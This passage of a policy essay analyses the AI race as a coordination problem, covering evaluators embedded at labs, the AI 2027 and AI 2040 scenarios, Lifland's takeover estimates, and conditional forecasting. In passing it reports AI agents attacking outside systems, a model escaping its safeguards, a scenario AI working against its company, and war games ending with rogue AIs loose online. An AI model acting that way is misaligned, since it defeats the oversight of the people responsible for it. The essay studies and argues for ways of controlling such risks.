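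Anthropic did accept it, in a small way. How much credit this deserves depends on how much the company gave up, because an insincere company might also accept a six-week wait for good publicity. A binding promise to wait 90 days after every new model would be harder to dismiss as publicity.

Amodei's proposal also fits the accusation only in part. Regulatory capture usually means rules that incumbents can afford and newcomers can't, whereas his proposal directly limits the leading companies, including his own. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can add to, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. But a requirement to admit evaluators would change little for Anthropic, which already has them.

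In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) criticized Amodei for trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. This agrees with the payoff tables, in which monitoring alone can sustain a pause in a stag hunt but does nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Karpf's objection is fair to the White House accord, but less fair to Amodei's November outline, which would make testing mandatory and let the government block a model.

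Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. They would depend on the company if it paid them, and they would soon apply for jobs there if they earned a fraction of what its engineers earn. This would be a serious problem even in a stag hunt, because a rival can't base its decision on reports it doesn't believe.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its review beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and that it published a finding awkward for the company in the same month as the share offering. This suggests more independence than Karpf expected. But the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most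 of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. That is probably true, but it is a problem for the whole scheme, because the facts that would convince a rival that Anthropic is holding back may also help the rival catch up. The draft treaty on superintelligence faced the same problem, since its inspections might leak secrets. One way around this is to let evaluators see everything and publish only a verdict, but then rivals have to trust the evaluators, which makes Karpf's question about who pays them more important.

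Some critics thought Anthropic shouldn't be at the frontier at all. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, calling for a ban on self-improving AI. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that if Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate, getting others to match them does little to make up for encouraging everyone to race. He added that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can also set an example.

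### A speed limit but no pause

Amodei denied that the odds of disaster are fixed, but in the same essay he called stopping or pausing "infeasible". Many of his colleagues seem to agree. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin said that the companies saw their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He also described "a collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that if people can invent something, someone eventually will. On this view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most anyone can do is slow development somewhat.

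Supporters of pacing chose it over a stronger measure partly because of the forecast, as they thought governments and companies might accept it. This is often good politics, since a limit that lets everyone continue is easier to accept.

The forecast is harder to defend on technical grounds. To enforce a worldwide speed limit, inspectors would have to find the large computing clusters, see what they were doing and judge whether a model was helping to build its successor too quickly. A pause would require much of the same inspection, and checking whether a company is training a new model may be easier than checking whether it is training one too fast. If a speed limit is feasible, verification can't be what rules out a pause. The obstacle would have to be that governments and companies don't want one.

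A speed limit could also lead to a pause. If thresholds blocked the next generation of models until safety improved, and it didn't, frontier development would stop even if the companies wanted to continue.

### What would count as success or failure?

The predictive reading is that companies will keep racing. A sustained slowdown at several leading companies would refute it, as would a binding limit that companies obeyed even when doing so hurt their interests. The prediction also needs a date to be testable in practice, because people can keep claiming that "they will never stop" however many predictions about next year fail.

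The diagnostic reading is a claim about what would happen if the conditions driving the race changed. If reliable evaluators worked at every leading company and a law fined companies that went too fast, but the companies raced anyway, then either the diagnosis would be wrong or the fines would be too small. If governments never pass such a law, the diagnosis might still be right, but nobody would have used it. Its defenders can't treat that as a success, because they have claimed that naming the trap informs action. If everybody named the trap for a decade without acting on it, that would count heavily against them.

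The record through December includes some monitoring, a few short delays and several proposals, but no limit that anyone could enforce against an unwilling company. This is consistent with either a slow start to building ways to control the race or a race in which companies make only gestures that don't threaten their competitive position.

Five months is too short to tell the two apart. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance each year of a binding limit, and another thinks there is a 5% chance. The first would give an 86% chance of seeing no limit after five months, and the second 98%. Someone who initially found them equally credible should now give the second forecaster a 53% chance of being right. After two years without a limit, that would rise to 65%.

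It is also hard to say what caused the changes that did occur. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, one of its models later escaped its safeguards, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and an election was approaching. These might have produced an accord and a few delays even if nobody had compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison probably had more influence on the form of the proposals than on whether anything changed, since embedded evaluators make little sense unless one thinks companies need to see what their rivals are doing.

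In January Anthropic has to decide whether to resume training or extend the delay, and the new Congress will meet the same month.

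## How can the argument be stated without inviting fatalism?

Companies and legislators will next decide how fast AI development should go while many people tell them that nobody can slow the race. Some of those people sincerely expect failure, and they don't have to hide it to avoid discouraging others. They can state their forecast as a conditional, so that listeners learn what the outcome depends on.

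### Three conditional forms

The simplest form is an if-then claim, such as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This form makes it obvious that people can prevent the outcome by not building superintelligence.

The book's full claim has a further condition, which Scher and colleagues quote at the start of their draft treaty. The claim applies only to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. That suggests a second way out, which is to wait until both are much better. The draft treaty relies on this, because it would last only until people could build superintelligence without catastrophic danger. Someone who knows only the book's title might think the claim holds forever.

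AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) uses softer wording, calling loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky defended bluntness, telling Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that someone had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds". But an if-then claim doesn't explain why anyone would build superhuman AI, and it doesn't reassure a listener who already believes that somebody will.

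A scenario with two endings can show readers that the outcome depends on a choice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research with a Chinese rival close behind. The company finds signs that its newest AI is working against it, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company carries on and humanity dies out, while in the other it slows down and people survive. Everything before the decision is the same, so readers can see what the decision changes.

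Readers of *AI 2027* can't tell how likely each ending is. Having two endings suggests even odds, but the authors wrote the race ending first and added the other to show "a more hopeful way things could end". MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario. The hopeful ending isn't especially happy either. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, later summed up its outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

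In July 2026 the same group published a scenario about what governments should do instead. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

It is hard to keep recommendations and predictions apart in a long story. Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the main policies are recommendations and nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow from them. But some details mix the two. In the scenario, Americans receive a much larger dividend from AI than foreigners do. The authors recommend paying both, but the size of the gap is their guess about what politicians would accept. Kokotajlo said he felt a bit bad that they hadn't made this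 clearer.

The third form gives a separate probability for each policy. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, estimated the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under several plans, assuming that governments or companies attempt each from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates, along with the range of odds that five *AI 2040* authors gave for each plan happening. The table converts Lifland's estimates into the chance of a takeover.

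| Plan | Chance of AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| Domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| Sabotage China's projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| Verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that the verified slowdown is substantially better than the rest. If we take each range's midpoint and leave out any plan not in the table, the overall chance of a takeover is about 61%. Avoiding a takeover wouldn't guarantee success. Lifland gives a 42% chance of a great future under the slowdown and 10% under the race.

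Forecasters have used the same form for narrower risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove almost 90% of the added risk.

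The study also showed how quickly a forecast's condition can be met. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Anyone who still quoted 0.3% after that was relying on forecasters who had thought the capability was years away.

### Rewriting one sentence

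A listener can agree or disagree with the sentence "Nobody can stop the AI race, and it will end in disaster," but can't learn from it what to do.

With the mechanism added, the argument becomes "Each company and country keeps racing because it would fall behind if it stopped alone, and the race will end in disaster." The word "alone" can prompt readers to ask what would happen if everyone stopped together.

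The next version adds a condition: "As long as countries can't check whether their rivals have slowed down, they will probably keep racing, and AI systems will probably take control from people." It also replaces "disaster" with an outcome people could recognise if it happened.

The condition identifies something that could be changed, so a writer can add, "The United States and China could change this by agreeing to slow down and letting each other inspect their data centres."

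An author who accepted Lifland's estimates could then add, "A takeover is about 75% likely if everyone races and 28% likely if the two countries make that agreement."

That still leaves out what the author expects, so the last addition is a forecast: "I give the agreement about one chance in ten. Allowing for the half-measures governments might take instead, I think a takeover is about 60% likely."

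This speaker is still a pessimist, but listeners can now dispute one of the speaker's numbers without rejecting the rest of the argument. A diplomat might think the agreement has a better chance than one in ten, while an engineer might doubt that inspections would work.

The full version is too long for a headline. A one-sentence version could be "AI will probably take control unless the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify." This omits the numbers but keeps the condition and the action that could change the outcome.

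### When people drop the condition

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These figures assumed what their report called the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Nine days later, with Britain in lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might stay below 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retreat from the first estimate, although it was an estimate for a different condition. (It was also much too low. More than 70,000 people had died in the United Kingdom by the end of the year.)

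The Imperial report projected 510,000 deaths assuming that the government took no measures and people took no precautions of their own. Many people would have stayed at home without an order, so the difference between 510,000 and the deaths under lockdown overstates how many deaths the lockdown prevented.

The rewritten sentence about AI has the same fault, because it compares the agreement with a race at full speed. If the agreement fails, governments might regulate their own companies instead, or the leading company might slow down a little. If we take the midpoint of each range in the table, the average chance of a takeover without the agreement is about 65%, so the agreement would cut the risk by 37 percentage points rather than 47.

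Climate researchers have had a similar problem for longer with RCP8.5, the highest of the four main emissions scenarios they used in the 2010s. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that scientists, policymakers and journalists often presented it as "business as usual". The scenario would require about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and would lead to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas they thought policies at the time would lead to about 3°C. Other researchers replied that total emissions so far had tracked RCP8.5 closely, which made it useful for studying the next few decades. That is a reason to keep the scenario, but not to call it a forecast for 2100. Hausfather and Peters also raised the fatalism objection, worrying that exaggerating the likelihood of the worst outcomes would make cutting emissions look harder than it was and encourage defeatism.

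Readers made a related mistake about the date in *AI 2027*. A note added in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" explained that its authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have a low probability. If 2027 has a 20% chance and each of the following eight years has 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives later.

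### Finding a pause and causing one

Even people who keep the condition may misunderstand it. If whatever leads governments to pause also affects the danger, then how often disaster occurs in the futures where they pause doesn't show how persuading them to pause would change the danger.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years. After an accident, governments pause half the time. Without one, they pause only 5% of the time. A pause always cuts the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60% after an accident and from 30% to 10% otherwise. In a thousand possible futures, we would expect:

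| | Futures with a pause | Disasters among them | Futures without a pause | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 100 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| No accident | 40 | 4 | 760 | 228 |
| Total | 140 | 64 (46%) | 860 | 308 (36%) |

Disaster is more common in the futures with a pause, even though the pause helps in every one of them. Most of the pauses come after an accident, when the world is already in much more danger. If governments paused in all thousand futures, there would be 200 disasters, and if they never paused, there would be 400. A pause therefore halves the risk, although comparing 46% with 36% makes it look harmful. The same error can also make a pause look more helpful than it is, as in the earlier example of cautious futures in which companies were careful anyway.

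Kokotajlo's war games show how this could happen. He told 80,000 Hours that his group had run about a hundred, with players playing governments, companies and AIs. Most started a few months before companies automated AI research. Perhaps three or four ended with a rogue AI loose on the internet and most data centres shut down internationally in response. Anyone who judged shutdowns by those games would associate shutdowns with extreme danger.

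About ten other games assumed from the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like the verified slowdown. These went much better on average, though some still ended in an AI takeover and one in dictatorship. They come closer to testing the effects of an agreement, since the players didn't need a catastrophe to reach one. But they are still games, and in the standard version the person playing the AIs could decide whether the AIs were safe.

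Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson has promoted since the late 1990s, have the same problem. Traders bet on what will happen if a government takes some decision, and the government uses the prices to decide. One contract might pay $1 if a disaster follows a pause and refund traders if there is no pause. A second would pay $1 if a disaster happens without a pause and refund traders if there is one. Both contracts only work for disasters that traders would survive. With the numbers above, well-informed traders would pay 46 cents for the first and 36 cents for the second. A government that took the difference in price to be the effect of a pause would reject a pause that would halve the risk.

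Cleverer traders wouldn't help, because the prices are already correct for the contracts as written. It helps if traders know what the government knows when it decides. Once everyone knows there has been an accident, the prices become 60 cents with a pause and 80 cents without. The problem returns if officials have a secret report of an accident, since traders will then treat a decision to pause as a sign of bad news. Another solution is to decide a small share of cases by lottery and settle bets only on those. An accident can't influence a lottery, so the prices would be 20 cents with a pause and 40 cents without. But it is hard to imagine a government leaving a decision about superintelligence to a lottery, even in a small share of cases.

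A forecaster can avoid the problem more easily by saying what stays the same. The phrase "if governments agreed to a pause next year, without any new accident to prompt it" is clumsy, but it makes the forecast about the effect of the agreement. Lifland's estimates assume that people attempt each plan from early 2029. They would be easier to interpret if they also specified the events leading up to the attempt.

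### Should the author admit to expecting failure?

An accurate conditional statement can still deceive. Suppose a campaigner tells donors that a treaty would cut the risk of takeover from 65% to 28%, but privately thinks the treaty has a 1% chance of happening. Donors will reasonably assume that the campaigner thinks its chances are better, and they might give their money to something else if they knew the campaigner's real estimate.

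The omission matters because people have to choose which policy to support. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to the verified slowdown lowers the risk by 0.47 points. Moving it to domestic regulation lowers the risk by 0.20 points. A donor should therefore prefer domestic regulation if the same money would raise its probability by more than 2.35 times as much as it would raise the probability of a verified slowdown. To judge that, the donor needs to know how likely each policy is now and what stands in its way.

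The AI Futures Project has been fairly open about the odds of the plan in *AI 2040*. Its launch post calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", which might suggest better odds than 3–15%, but the group published those odds in a supplement. (80,000 Hours gives the range as 5–20% for the plan or something like it.) Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo". Kokotajlo was blunter in the podcast. He thought researchers could probably work out how to make AI safe if the world carried out the plan really well, but his overall view was that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

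They also had a reason to publish a plan they didn't expect governments to adopt. Alexander, who supports the plan, cited Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Kokotajlo said that people in Washington know what is politically feasible today but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. A plan with a 10% chance of adoption can be worth writing if a crisis would make adoption much more likely but leave no time to write one.

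A critic might answer that publishing low odds makes them lower, as it could in a stag hunt. But an author can reduce the harm by explaining the odds and revising them in public. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he found the AI company employees' statement on pacing very encouraging. Keeping the estimate secret is also risky, because donors or officials who later learn that an author never expected the treaty to pass may stop believing the rest of the argument.

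Someone who mentions a treaty when asking for money, votes or years of work should include an overall estimate. An engineer explaining how inspections work can leave it out, because nobody will take the explanation as a forecast.

### Should people treat catastrophe as certain?

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy would object that these probabilities make it easier to do nothing. In a 2002 book he argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't believe it, so telling them it is possible doesn't lead them to act. He proposed that we treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future in order to avert it, a view known in English as enlightened doomsaying.

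Dupuy drew on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb. Dupuy's essay in Inference retells Anders's parable of Noah, who puts on sackcloth and ashes to mourn the victims of a flood that hasn't happened yet. The deaths become real to the crowd because Noah acts as though they had already happened. The parable ends with an offer to help build an ark, "so that this may become false".

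The essay concedes that "no one is much motivated to avoid the inevitable", and that it isn't clear how anyone could. It draws its answer from nuclear deterrence, which works only if nuclear war is possible enough to frighten people but still avoidable. So the essay holds that both the catastrophe and its absence belong to the future, and that there must remain some uncertainty about which will occur.

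Announcing certainty has some merit. In the earlier example of a self-defeating forecast, an honest forecaster had to announce a 60% risk, but announcing 100% would have reduced the risk to 40%.

But that calculation assumes that people take the most precautions when told that disaster is certain. If they took "certain" literally, they would think precautions were useless and take none. The prophecy works only on people who hear "certain unless we act", a condition it leaves unstated. Anders's parable needs the ark for the same reason. Research on health warnings also favours stating the condition, since frightening messages had about twice the effect when they told people they could do something about the danger.

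It also matters which event people treat as certain. If every government were certain that superintelligence would kill its own citizens, each would have a strong reason not to build it. But in a stag hunt, governments would all race if they were certain that their rivals would build it anyway. Noah's flood was different because it didn't depend on what people expected each other to do.

The nuclear example gives Dupuy less support than it seems to. His essay opens with Robert McNamara, the former American defence secretary, who denied that deterrence had saved humanity in the Cold War. McNamara said that "we lucked out" and that the world had come very close to catastrophe twenty or thirty times. If he was right, the absence of nuclear war isn't good evidence that dreading a catastrophe as inevitable prevents it.

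Dupuy's point about belief is better than his remedy. A bare probability is easy to ignore, and people may need to picture an outcome before they take it seriously. *AI 2027* gave millions of readers such a picture in its race ending, without having to claim that the outcome was certain. A writer can mourn the future victims in as much detail as Noah did and also explain what would save them.

### What a fair statement contains

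A fair conditional statement names a recognisable outcome and a date by which it would happen, explains what drives people towards it, and identifies a lever and somebody who could use it. It keeps the condition in the same sentence as the probability. The probability without the lever should be based on what would probably happen if nobody used it, which may be better than the worst case. The probabilities with and without the lever should assume an otherwise identical world. The author should then say how likely people are to use the lever, why they may not, and what the overall risk is.

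An author who accepted Lifland's figures might write:

"Countries are racing because none can check whether the others have slowed down. Unless the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can inspect, I think there is about a 65% chance that AI systems take control from people by 2045. If they made that agreement in 2029, without a disaster to force them into it, I think the chance would be about 28%. I put the chance of such an agreement at 10%, mainly because neither government wants foreign inspectors in its data centres, so my overall estimate of an AI takeover by 2045 is about 61%. I would raise the 10% if either government let the other inspect even one site."

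(The 2045 date, the reason and the last sentence are invented for the example.)
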